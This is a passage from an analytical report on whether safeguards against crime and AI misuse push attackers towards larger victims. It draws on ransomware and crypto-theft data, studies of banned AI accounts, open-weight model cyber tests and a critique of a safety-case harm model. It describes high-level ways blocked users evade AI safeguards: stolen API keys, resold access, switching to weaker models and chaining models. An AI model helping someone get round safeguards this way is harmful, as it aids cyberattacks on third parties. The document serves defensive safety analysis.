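Chainalysis's median is by far the lowest, probably because its method can pick up small payments by victims who never hire a negotiator, whereas Coveware and GuidePoint see only victims who ask for help. GuidePoint says its cases lean towards severe attacks and many of its clients have cyber insurance, which may affect whether they pay. About six of its clients paid in that quarter, compared with nine of 18 a year before. The total therefore fell from about $2.2 million to $1.9 million, even though GuidePoint handled 61 percent more cases and the average payment rose.

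Sophos's payment rate is higher partly because it covers only victims whose data the attackers encrypted, and these have a stronger reason to pay than victims threatened only with publication of their data. The survey also leaves out organisations with more than 5,000 employees, so a falling median in it is not evidence about the largest companies.

Larger organisations seem better able to stop an attack. According to Sophos (2026), 46 percent of those with 3,001 to 5,000 employees stopped the attack before encryption or extortion, compared with 34 percent of those with 100 to 250. In the choice rule, this lowers p for larger victims, which offsets part of their higher V.

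Many counts of attacks come from leak sites, where gangs name their victims to pressure them. A victim who pays quickly may never appear there. Arete told Chainalysis that several groups had reposted old victims or copied names from other groups' sites in 2025. Such false claims make attacks look more common and payment look rarer, so both the 50 percent increase in attacks and the 28 percent payment rate are uncertain.

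Ransomware gangs have continued to name more victims. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a record 2,830 in the third quarter of 2026, and GuidePoint counted 2,760. The similar totals confirm the increase, but they don't measure how badly the victims suffered.

The damage can also far exceed the ransoms, as it did in the Change Healthcare case. The attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 stopped production in several countries and cost an estimated $2.5 billion, about three times the total ransoms Chainalysis found that gangs received that year.

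### What gangs did when victims stopped paying

The history of a single gang avoids some of these sampling problems. CL0P has run five campaigns in which it found or bought an unknown flaw in widely used business software, stole data from as many organisations as possible and then tried to extort each of them. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates how many paid:

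| Software CL0P exploited | Year | Organisations affected | Share who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion | 2021 | More than 100 | Close to 25% |
| GoAnywhere | 2023 | 100 to 150 | Close to 20% |
| MOVEit | 2023 | 2,000 to 3,000 | About 2.5% |
| Cleo | 2024 | Several hundred | None that Coveware recorded |

At these rates, about 25 victims paid in the first campaign and 50 to 75 in the third. CL0P made up for a much lower payment rate by reaching more organisations. After the Cleo campaign failed, it used the same method in 2025 against Oracle's business software, and few victims replied. CL0P responded to falling income by repeating its method, roughly as the work-averse attacker model predicts.

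Medusa, a gang that had taken whatever access it could find, comes closer to retargeting. In 2025, one of its members offered a BBC employee 15 percent of any ransom for access through their work computer. Coveware notes that the BBC is far larger than Medusa's usual victims. It also reports that other groups that had kept to smaller companies had begun attacking large ones as well, using more expensive methods. In these cases the same attackers sought more valuable targets, but Coveware doesn't say how many groups did so or how often they succeeded.

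The Silent Ransom gang selects victims such as law firms, whose clients' secrets give it unusual leverage. Its members call employees while posing as technical support, and some have walked into law offices and persuaded staff to let them use a computer. Coveware predicts that the campaign will eventually affect most of the 100 highest-earning American law firms. But the gang was already concentrating on law firms and insurers in 2025, so there is no clear sign that a new obstacle pushed it towards them.

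Some gangs put more pressure on the victims they already had. Arete describes gangs that contacted a victim's employees and customers, or searched the stolen data for material that would make their threats more specific. Coveware mentions hoax emergency calls that send armed police to executives' homes. Counts of victims by revenue would not show this change, although it makes each attack worse.

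Coveware expects some gangs to go back to encrypting victims' computers, because most victims now refuse to pay for a promise to delete stolen data and encryption has always been more likely to produce a payment. Hospitals would then have more outages and fewer attacks that only steal records. Refusing to pay for deletion could therefore reduce gangs' income while making the remaining attacks more harmful.

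Police action produced another kind of displacement, in which rival groups took over. According to Google Cloud, LockBit and several other leading groups disappeared or declined sharply, but Qilin and Akira replaced them, and the number of victims listed on leak sites reached a record in 2025.

### A few enormous cryptocurrency thefts

Cryptocurrency theft has moved towards larger victims more clearly than ransomware has. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, published on 30 October 2026, attributes 100 thefts since 2017 to hackers working for North Korea. Five of them account for $9.1 billion, or 71 percent of the $12.8 billion stolen. The other 95 averaged about $39 million.

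The largest cryptocurrency theft took place on 29 October 2026, when hackers removed about $6.36 billion from the exchange Binance, most of it in about 20 minutes. The exchange's first findings suggest that the hackers may have got in through an engineer's laptop (Martin, 2026, *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds*). By the next day, cryptocurrency issuers and others had frozen nearly $2.7 billion of the money.

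One theft this large can determine a whole year's result. *Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026* (Francis, 2026) puts losses at $8.74 billion by early November, compared with $2.51 billion in 2025. Without the Binance theft, the 2026 figure would be $2.38 billion, close to the 2025 total. A count that ended on 28 October would have shown no dramatic change.

Losses from cryptocurrency theft were already concentrated in a few large attacks, and have become more so. In 2025, the three largest thefts made up 69 percent of losses from cryptocurrency services, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise*. Asia Times reports that the largest theft that year was more than 1,000 times the size of the median one. North Korean hackers were making fewer attacks with higher payouts, according to The Record's *Over $3.4 billion in crypto stolen throughout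 2025*.

Better defences may have contributed. Thefts from decentralised finance (financial services that run as programs on a blockchain) have stayed comparatively low, and four of North Korea's five largest thefts were from centralised exchanges, which hold customers' money themselves. Hackers who found the programs harder to exploit might have turned to the exchanges. But North Korean hackers haven't given up on decentralised services, since they took $291 million from one, KelpDAO, in 2026.

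Small thefts increased too, which doesn't fit the idea that stronger defences drove thieves to richer victims. The Block reports that thefts from individuals' wallets rose from 7.3 percent of stolen value in 2022 to 44 percent in 2024, and that there were 158,000 such thefts in 2025. If every theft had become harder, the smallest should have disappeared first. It seems more likely that ordinary thieves found plenty of easy victims while a well-funded state team got better at robbing exchanges.

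### Chip cards and online fraud

In the mid-2000s, Britain introduced chip cards with PINs, an older example of a defence that blocked one method of fraud across a whole country. The chip produces a new code for each purchase, so a criminal who copies the magnetic stripe can't use the copy at a chip terminal. Online purchases don't use the chip, because the shopper types in the card number instead.

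APACS, then the trade body for British payments, published the losses on UK cards by type of fraud:

| Type of fraud | 2004 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost or stolen cards | £114 million | £54 million |
| Cards intercepted in the post | £73 million | £10 million |
| Counterfeit cards | £130 million | £170 million |
| Identity theft | £37 million | £47 million |
| Online, phone and mail order | £151 million | £328 million |
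| Total | £505 million | £610 million |

Losses from lost, stolen and intercepted cards fell by about £123 million, while losses from online, phone and mail-order fraud rose by £177 million. Counterfeiting increased because criminals used copies of British cards in countries where shops still read the magnetic stripe. A similar change occurred in the United States after it switched to chips. According to the Federal Reserve, in-person fraud fell from about $3.7 billion to $2.9 billion between 2015 and 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion.

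These numbers don't measure how much fraud moved because of the chip. Online shopping was growing quickly in both countries, so online fraud would have increased anyway. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need to compare online fraud with the trend in similar countries that hadn't yet adopted chips, as the displacement quotient does with its comparison area.

Criminals shifted to other methods and places, with no sign that they moved to richer victims. They could still steal from the same accounts, but not at the same tills. The shift was also partly temporary. British card losses were higher in 2008 than before the chip arrived, but by 2011 they had fallen well below the pre-chip level, to about £340 million, as banks and shops improved their online checks and more countries adopted chips. The chip's apparent effect on losses therefore depended on the year in which it was judged.

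### How much the defences explain

Each of these series fits one of the five outcomes better than the others, but none of them isolates the effect of a defence.

| Evidence | Outcome it fits best | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Higher median payment in Chainalysis data | Composition effect | Chainalysis has yet to identify some payments |
| Fewer large mid-market victims in 2024, from Black Kite | Tail harm falls too, with some attacks moving to smaller companies | CL0P's unusually large campaign in 2023 |
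| Larger clients at Coveware | Retargeting | Different gangs, or larger companies seeking help more often |
| Lower median payment in Sophos survey | Tail harm falls too, if ransoms track harm | Victims negotiate better, and the largest are missing |
| Larger cryptocurrency thefts, from TRM Labs | Retargeting | More skilled attackers and exchanges that hold more money |
| More online card fraud after chips | Route substitution | Growth in online shopping |

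The LockBit raid may also have produced some diffusion of benefits. Police discovered that the gang had kept stolen data after victims paid to have it deleted. This gave victims of other gangs a reason not to pay, even though the police hadn't targeted those gangs. Payment rates fell sharply the next year, but they had been falling since 2022, and backups were also improving.

Attackers' costs also fell while their income per attack was shrinking. Chainalysis's payment rate dropped from 78.9 percent in 2022 to 28.8 percent in 2025. The average price of access to a victim's network fell from $1,427 to $439 between early 2023 and early 2026, according to the crime prevention company Darkweb IQ, which attributes the fall partly to AI-assisted tools. The lower payment rate alone would multiply the choice rule's cut-off by about 2.7, which should have led gangs to abandon many small victims. If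 access were a gang's only cost, the two changes together would instead lower the cut-off by about 16 percent.

Gangs have other costs, and the payment rates depend on unreliable leak-site claims, so this is only a rough illustration. It shows how gangs could face strong pressure to target larger victims and still attack many small ones. If access prices had not fallen, the lower payment rates might have shifted attacks towards larger victims more than the data show.

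Most of these defences reduced a gang's chance of getting paid, while many AI safeguards make its tools more expensive. Tool prices would have to rise a lot to matter to a successful gang. Chainalysis estimates that the brokers who sell access to networks received at least $14 million in 2025, less than 2 percent of what gangs collected in ransoms. Some gangs break in without a broker, but for those that use one, even doubling the price would take little from a large ransom. However, access to a big company's most powerful accounts still sells at a premium, which suggests that few criminals have the skill to get it and that a safeguard could protect large victims by preventing AI from supplying that skill.

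## Where people blocked by one AI model go next

Whether a safeguard can keep that skill from attackers depends on what else they can use. When a developer refuses or bans someone, that person has six options.

| Option | Main cost to the user | AI help left against a well-defended victim | What the developer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persist with the same model | Time and new accounts | All of it, if the user gets through | More attempts |
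| Switch to a commercial model with weaker safeguards | A new subscription | Nearly all of it, if the other model is as capable | Silence |
| Run an open-weight model | Computing power | Roughly what the best models offered some months earlier | Silence |
| Buy or steal access | A fee, and the risk of a swindle | All of it, within the model's refusals and filters | Activity under another name |
| Do without AI | Labour and skill | None | Silence |
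| Give up | The gain from the attack | None needed | Silence |

Four of these options look the same in the developer's records, so there is little direct evidence about them. Most of that evidence comes from threat reports, in which developers describe users they have caught, and from tests of the models that a blocked user might switch to.

### What some blocked users did

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the clearest case. In October 2025, a user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help and kept most of the original themes. The user also described running Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek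 and Qwen on local machines, and may have used them for the campaign instead. This therefore looks like route substitution.

The campaign attracted almost no attention. The YouTube videos that OpenAI found had fewer than ten views each, and the most popular image on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. The refusal doesn't seem to explain this, because operators who did get ChatGPT's help fared no better. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two other groups, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write comments and draw cartoons about American data centres and tariffs, and most of their posts also drew little or no response.

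Those two groups used ChatGPT for this work instead of downloading a Chinese model, though good ones were available. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, so they connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. OpenAI says it can't tell why they chose ChatGPT, but some AI users, like burglars, may stick with what they know.

Other users don't need to move after a ban, because they already use models from several companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports a growing number of such users. One was an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned after an earlier disruption and had ChatGPT write prompts apparently meant for another company's video generator. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes a group that refined a phishing system with ChatGPT and wanted to run it on DeepSeek. Axios also reports that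 Anthropic had flagged one of the groups OpenAI disrupted. That group may have used both companies' models from the start, so the overlap doesn't show that OpenAI drove it to Claude.

OpenAI did not describe a blocked user turning to a more valuable victim in any of these cases. But most of them involve propaganda, and propagandists choose victims for political reasons, so they have little reason to switch. The same is true of many spies. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* describes a China-based group that used Gemini, Google's model, to gather information on particular people in Pakistan, and another group that looked up email addresses and account details for a phishing campaign against Ukraine.

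Fraudsters have more reason to change victims. OpenAI banned a network in Cambodia that ran a fake dating service for Indonesian men and aimed its adverts at people interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The scammers had ChatGPT write daily reports that gave each victim a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to take in a final payment. If a developer recognised the same network on new accounts, it could compare these values before and after the ban. The comparison would be unusually direct evidence of whether the network had changed its targets, though the values are only the scammers' estimates.

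### Access for sale

A blocked user can also pay someone else for access. According to TechAfrica News (2026), Google found that the underground service Xanthorox advertised its own AI but relied on commercial models. Exposed API keys, which let a program use a model on the key owner's account, also supply a black market. Google's summary of its May 2026 findings, reposted by traeai, describes middlemen who provide anonymous access to premium models, and software that automatically registers accounts and exploits free trials.

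Services that resell access to AI models weaken bans and identity checks more than refusals and filters, because the buyer avoids the sign-up checks but can still have requests refused or filtered. If a developer shuts the accounts behind a service like Xanthorox, all of its customers lose access at once. A stolen key is more worrying under tiered access, since it might carry a vetted owner's permissions.

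People who buy or steal access can keep most of the added capability AI gives them. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) describes a hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) who used stolen API keys to attack several victims. According to Anthropic, a campaign like this would have required many skilled operators a year earlier.

That history also suggests that a lone hacktivist, who can't hire a team, would lose more without AI than a state agency or an established gang, which can go back to its own staff and tools. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports a similar assessment from Google. If some of today's severe attacks come from people who could never have managed them alone, a safeguard that left them with no AI would reduce tail harm. It would do much less against attackers who were dangerous before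 AI.

### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The researchers left out other accounts banned in the same period that lacked enough detail to match the user's activity to ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. They recorded 13,873 actions across the 832 accounts.

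They gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three parts:

- Up to 35 points for threat, which covers how clear the user's intent was, how skilled the user seemed and how hard the user tried to avoid detection.
- Up to 35 points for what the researchers call vulnerability, meaning how much the model could contribute to the harm and how far the product allowed the user to automate it.
- Up to 30 points for impact, meaning the actual or potential consequences.

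Because the score is the sum of its parts, a user could in principle score 70 without earning any points for impact. Guru and colleagues chose this design to notice someone who builds working malware with Claude even if there is no sign yet of a victim. The score therefore measures how worrying a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

Most users wanted help with preparation. About 69 percent used Claude to develop tools, mainly malware, and 65 percent used it to disguise code. Only 54 users, or 6.5 percent, used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one computer to others inside a victim's network. Their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all users, and no other technique distinguished high-risk users so clearly. Skill was a poor predictor of risk. Its correlation with the rest of the score was 0.28, so it accounted for about 8 percent of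 the variation. The number of techniques a user employed was no better a predictor, and the choice of product made no clear difference.

Some of the link between lateral movement and high scores may come from the scoring itself, which gives such techniques the most weight. But the techniques matter, as the user with the maximum score shows. This spy group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. It used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk users each used about as many. Unlike them, it had software that let Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, carry out long stretches of the attack without waiting for instructions.

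Attacking a well-defended victim usually takes many steps, because an intruder in a large network has to pass through many computers to reach anything valuable. An attacker who needs Claude at every step loses far more from a ban than one who needed a single script and already has it.

The study doesn't grade victims by size or value. The impact points may partly reflect a victim's importance, but they also reflect much else, so a rising score doesn't mean attackers have moved to bigger targets. The study also stops at the ban, so it doesn't track whether users move to other models.

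Its most striking result is that the share of users with medium or higher risk rose from 33.5 percent in the first half of the year to 56.1 percent in the second. The share could have risen because Anthropic's safeguards drove away low-risk users. If the second half of the sample contained 40 percent fewer accounts than the first, the number of riskier users would have stayed about the same. If both halves contained the same number of accounts, the number of riskier users would have risen by about two thirds. Guru and colleagues say that a growing number of people use AI for cyber operations, which suggests that the loss of low-risk users doesn't explain the whole rise. They also acknowledge that better detection may explain part of it.

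The techniques changed in the same direction. Requests for help with phishing fell by 8.6 percent, while requests to list the accounts on a system, which usually come from someone already inside it, rose by 8.9 percent. Low-skilled users were among those who moved on to live intrusions. This is evidence that misuse became more ambitious, but more capable models could have caused the change even if safeguards played no part.

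### Who gets caught

Threat reports can only describe users whom someone noticed. Suppose 900 careless people and 100 skilled ones misuse a model, and the developer catches half of the careless ones but only 5 percent of the skilled ones. Skilled users make up 10 percent of the whole group, but about 1 percent of the 455 people caught and 17 percent of those who escape. A study of the banned accounts would make misuse look more amateurish than it is.

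The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Investigators may spend most of their time on the worst cases. Guru and colleagues also needed detailed records, and people who asked for a single phishing email are less likely to leave them. Without knowing how detection differs between users, we can't tell which bias is larger.

Blocked users who switch to another model are the hardest for a developer to detect. OpenAI only learned that the Takaichi campaign had continued because the user came back and pasted in a status report. A user who was just as determined but never returned would look like someone who had given up. We therefore can't use threat reports to estimate what proportion of blocked users switch, and a developer that finds few switchers shouldn't conclude that few exist.

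Investigations that begin with the victim avoid part of this problem. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Gemini's records and on the work of Mandiant, Google's incident response business. Victims call in Mandiant after a break-in, so it can come across attackers who never used Gemini. But a victim's computers may hold little evidence of whether the attacker used a model, or which one.

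### How good the substitutes are

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) report tests from July 2026 in which the cost of defeating safeguards varied more than a hundredfold between leading models. Someone who fails with one company's model may therefore succeed with another's at far lower cost.

Open-weight models have even fewer barriers. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

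A developer can still leave dangerous skills out of an open-weight model before releasing it. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in autumn 2026. It removed hacking data from the training material and practice tasks but kept general coding skills. Moonshot said it didn't want to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights (ChinaTechNews, *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, 2026). *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) calls the launch announcement unusually frank about how Moonshot reduced the model's ability to write working exploits. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test of models' ability to exploit real software flaws.

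| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts raised the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as K3, which came out three months earlier. Attackers gained much more from ordinary progress over those months than they lost to the cuts.

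The DeepSeek result makes the cuts smaller still, because an attacker can recover about half of the missing skill by using V4.1-Flash. A safeguard deprives a user of the difference in skill between the model it protects and the best substitute the user can reach, which here is 4.8 points instead of 9.5.

Commercial models had a larger lead over open-weight ones in July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares K3 with the strongest American models, run with their main safeguards switched off. The comparison therefore shows roughly how much capability an attacker would lose by using K3 instead of an unguarded version of the best model.

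One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. A separate test used 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The most serious outcome was gaining the ability to run any code, which K3 never achieved and the strongest models achieved for 20 flaws on average.

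UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack "small, weakly defended" company systems without human help once it has a way in. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) suggests that K3 has enough hacking knowledge but is unreliable, because it has trouble keeping a long operation on track after setbacks.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best open-weight models it tested trailed closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts that model's hacking ability level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older. A safeguard on the strongest model therefore delays attackers' access to similar skills by months. The delay helps most if defenders use it to fix the flaws that the strongest models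 can find.

### Easy victims and hard ones

One developer's safeguards achieve almost nothing against simple attacks, because the people it blocks can use another model. Many models can write a convincing phishing email, so an attacker only has to get past the weakest safeguards on the market. The same is true of difficult attacks if a second company sells an equally capable model with weak safeguards.

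The argument is weaker when only a few well-guarded models can do the job. As with layered defences, a small loss of reliability at each step compounds over a long attack. If one of the strongest models has a 65 percent chance of completing the 32-step test, K3 has a 10 percent chance, and every step is equally hard, the strong model would succeed at each step 98.7 percent of the time and K3 93.1 percent. The table applies those per-step rates to a five-step attack on a small victim and a 32-step attack on a large one.

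| | Small victim worth $10,000 | Large victim worth $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success with a strong model | 93% | 65% |
| Chance of success with K3 | 70% | 10% |
| Successful attacks prevented if everyone switches to K3 | About 25% | About 85% |
| Expected takings lost per attempt | $2,300 | $5.5 million |

On these assumptions, forcing attackers onto a weaker model protects the large victim much better than the small one. A safeguard that added the same cost to every attack had the opposite effect. Attackers left with a weaker model would also tend to move towards easier victims, as some terrorists have done, rather than towards the high-value targets that critics worry about.

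The protection may be weaker than this, because attackers can try again. With a 10 percent chance per attempt, ten attempts give a 65 percent chance of at least one success. AISI estimates that a run of the same test costs about $46 with GLM-5.2, so ten runs of a similar model might cost a few hundred dollars. The test network has no active defenders, but a real company could notice the failed attempts and shut the intruder out. The large victim's protection therefore depends partly on its own monitoring.

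The last row of the table shows that an attacker targeting the small victim would switch to K3 if getting past the strong model's safeguards cost more than $2,300, while one targeting the large victim would pay up to $5.5 million to keep using the strong model. As in the earlier worked example, a higher price won't deter the people with the most valuable targets, so the safeguards on the strongest models have to stop them almost completely.

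In the table, the most valuable victims are also the hardest to attack, but real attackers can look for important targets that are easier to attack. A rural hospital or a small town's water utility, for example, may have weak defences, and K3 could be good enough to attack it. Once an adequate open-weight model is available, safeguards on the strongest models offer these victims little protection, and improving their own defences may protect them more.

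These figures also go out of date quickly. K3.1 Pro is far better than K3 at exploiting software flaws, so today's best open-weight model probably has a higher than 10 percent chance of success. Closed models have improved too, and they may now outperform open-weight models on harder networks than the one in the test. The same safeguard could therefore prevent most attacks on a particular company in July and very few by the following spring, even if nobody learned to get around it.

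## What present safeguard evaluations can and cannot detect

A developer rarely learns where blocked users go, but it can measure how hard its safeguards are to get past. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest published method for turning that measurement into an estimate of harm. The paper is the basis for the AI Security Institute's proposal to measure safeguards by attacker effort. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In the paper's example, a hypothetical developer argues that its safeguards keep the expected harm from misuse of its AI assistant below a threshold.

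### From testers' hours to expected harm

Experts write a set of harmful requests that covers what an attacker would need to ask, and testers try to get the assistant to answer them. The developer scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards. For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the time spent getting past the safeguards.

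Account bans need a separate test, because testers who kept losing their accounts would have little time left to look for jailbreaks. The developer leaves the accounts open, tells testers when they would have been banned, and adds a time penalty. To set the penalty, a second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. The developer then combines the testers' curves and extends them beyond the length of the test.

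These curves feed into a formula for the harm expected from one pathway, such as making a particular weapon:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

- R is the expected harm per year.
- a is the expected number of attempts per year.
- D is the expected damage per successful attempt.
- t is the time an attacker invests in an attempt.
- p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker invests time t.
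- f(t) is the probability density of t, which describes how many attackers give up early and how many persevere.

The integral gives the average chance of success across all these attackers. Multiplying it by a gives the expected number of successes, and multiplying that by D gives the expected harm.

The developer needs p(t) for three situations: no assistant, an assistant without safeguards, and an assistant with them. Experts estimate the first two, partly from tests of what the model can do. The testers' curves supply the third:

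p′(r/Q + E(r)) = p(r/Q)

Here p′ is the chance of success with safeguards and p is the chance without them. The attacker has had r requests answered, would make Q requests a day without safeguards, and needs time E(r) to get all r past the safeguards. In other words, the attacker makes the same progress as without safeguards but takes longer.

Suppose an attacker must spend two days on evasion for every day of useful work, so 30 days with safeguards achieve as much as 10 days without them. If each day of useful work adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success, safeguards reduce that chance from 3 to 1 percent for an attacker who gives up after 30 days, and from 6 to 2 percent for one who gives up after 60. With 50 attackers of each kind a year and $10 million of damage per success, safeguards cut expected annual harm from $45 million to $15 million.

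Clymer and colleagues define the assistant's uplift as the harm with the safeguarded assistant minus the harm with no assistant at all. If a day's work without the assistant adds only 0.01 percentage points, the same attackers would cause $4.5 million of harm without it. The safeguarded assistant therefore adds $10.5 million. (The paper's formula for harm without an assistant contains the success curve for the unguarded assistant, apparently a misprint.)

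This method can distinguish a safeguard that takes attackers an afternoon to bypass from one that takes them months, which a simple refusal rate can't do. It can also show that a safeguard has weakened after release, because testers keep looking for jailbreaks and may use ones that other people post or sell. In one simulation, the risk passes the threshold three months after the appearance of a jailbreak that works on every request, so a developer that responds within a month would be in time. But some attacks take only days, and Clymer and colleagues leave that problem open.

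### What the method holds fixed

The uplift model rests on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some are false, but say a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. The right-hand column lists reasons to doubt each assumption for cybercrime.

| Assumption | Possible failure in cybercrime |
|---|---|
| Causing large-scale harm takes at least two weeks | An AI agent may finish an attack in hours |
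| The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time | Attackers may quit, or make fewer and larger attacks |
| Attempts succeed or fail independently | One shared jailbreak can help many attackers at once |
| AI affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | AI can also identify richer victims |
| Attackers make the same requests in the same order, but spend longer on evasion | Blocked attackers may change their plan or their tools |
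| Attackers need only a fixed number of requests per day | An automated attack may benefit from thousands |

The safety case also requires the developer to keep its safeguards running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological filters did not run on some of its traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. A test of the filters would not have revealed the gap.

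The model covers only novices, whom it defines as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Its calculation therefore excludes ransomware gangs and intelligence agencies. The developer must argue separately, from expert judgement, that the assistant can't raise risk above the threshold in any other way.

These simplifications make more sense for biological weapons, which seem to be the paper's main focus, since its formulas count "synthesis" attempts. If almost any successful attack would be a catastrophe, using a single value of D loses little accuracy. The damage from cyberattacks, however, varies by a factor of thousands.

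The formula also assumes that attackers never abandon the assistant. If each day of useful work in the earlier example required 20 days of evasion, an attacker with 30 days would have a chance of about 0.14 percent, compared with 0.3 percent without the assistant. The formula would then imply that releasing the assistant reduces harm because it wastes attackers' time. Real attackers would switch to whatever gives them the best chance, so p′ should never fall below the chance they would have with the best alternative, including other AI models.

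Attackers can also combine models. In tests for RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one AI model built on progress that a different model had made on the same system. An attacker might therefore need a well-guarded model only for the hardest step, and testers who try to get every request past its safeguards would overestimate the effort an attack takes.

### One average for very different victims

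Because a and D are fixed, the result can't show a shift towards larger victims. For example, attackers might make 100 attempts a year, 90 on targets where success would cause $1 million of damage and 10 on targets where it would cause $100 million, each with a 5 percent chance of success. They would succeed five times a year on average, and expected annual harm would be 0.05 × (90 × $1 million + 10 × $100 million), or $54.5 million. The average damage per success, D, would be $10.9 million.

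A safeguard then halves the number of successes, but stops only attacks on the smaller targets. The attackers still succeed against smaller targets twice a year and against larger ones once every two years, so expected harm is $52 million a year, a reduction of less than 5 percent. Using the old average harm per success, a model would multiply 2.5 successes by $10.9 million to get $27.25 million, a reduction of 50 percent.

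The table adds two cases. In the first, five of the 50 blocked attackers move to larger targets. In the second, the safeguard blocks half of the attempts on larger targets and none of the rest, perhaps because it takes away a skill that only those attacks need.

| Effect of the safeguard | Successes per year | Harm according to the average | True expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | $54.5m | $54.5m |
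| Stops 50 attempts on smaller targets | 2.5 | $27.25m | $52m |
| Stops the same 50, but five attackers move to larger targets | 2.75 | $30m | $77m |
| Stops five attempts on larger targets | 4.75 | $51.8m | $29.5m |

In the third row, the model's estimate of harm falls by almost half, but actual harm rises by about 40 percent. The last row has the opposite error, since the safeguard prevents almost half of all harm but the model shows almost no reduction. A developer that relied on the average would choose the safeguard in the second row over the one in the fourth, and would prevent a tenth as much harm.

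### Counting each class separately

The repair is to calculate harm separately for each class of attacker i and each class of target j, and then add up the results:

R = Σ a(i,j) × D(i,j) × ∫ p(i,j,t) f(i,j,t) dt

The sum runs over every combination of i and j. In the second row of the table, the smaller targets contribute 40 × 5% × $1 million, or $2 million, and the larger ones contribute 10 × 5% × $100 million, or $50 million. This gives the correct total of $52 million.

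Separate classes prevent a composition effect from distorting the estimate, but they don't predict retargeting. For that, the developer needs to let the number of attempts change:

a(i,j) after = Σ m(i,k,j) × a(i,k) before

This sum runs over the old target classes k, and m(i,k,j) is the share of attempts by class i attackers that moves from k to j. In the third row, 40 of the 90 attackers on smaller targets stay (44 percent), 45 quit (50 percent) and five switch to larger targets (6 percent). Fifteen attackers now go after larger targets, which gives the $77 million.

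| Data needed | Possible source | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Banned accounts, incident reports | Victims seldom report failed attacks |
| Damage per success | Insurance claims, hospital records | The worst incidents are rare |
| Chance of success | Attacks on test networks with different defences | Test networks often lack people defending them |
| Time attackers will invest | Case histories, interviews with offenders | People who quit early leave few traces |
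| Movement between targets | Histories of the same attackers before and after a safeguard | Most blocked users vanish from the developer's records |

The last item is the most important for retargeting and the hardest to get. Threat reports can't supply it, because they cover only some of the users a developer catches. CyberScoop quotes Anthropic as saying that the cases in its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) "aren't typical misuse." More generally, AI changes so quickly that it is hard to test safeguards under realistic conditions or collect systematic data on how well they work, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

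Choosing the attacker classes also takes some care. Anthropic concluded from its 832 banned accounts that orchestration, meaning organising AI to carry out many steps of an attack, now separates high-risk users from low-risk ones better than technical skill does. Budget and persistence may also be better dividing lines than skill, because they determine how much an attacker can do to evade safeguards.

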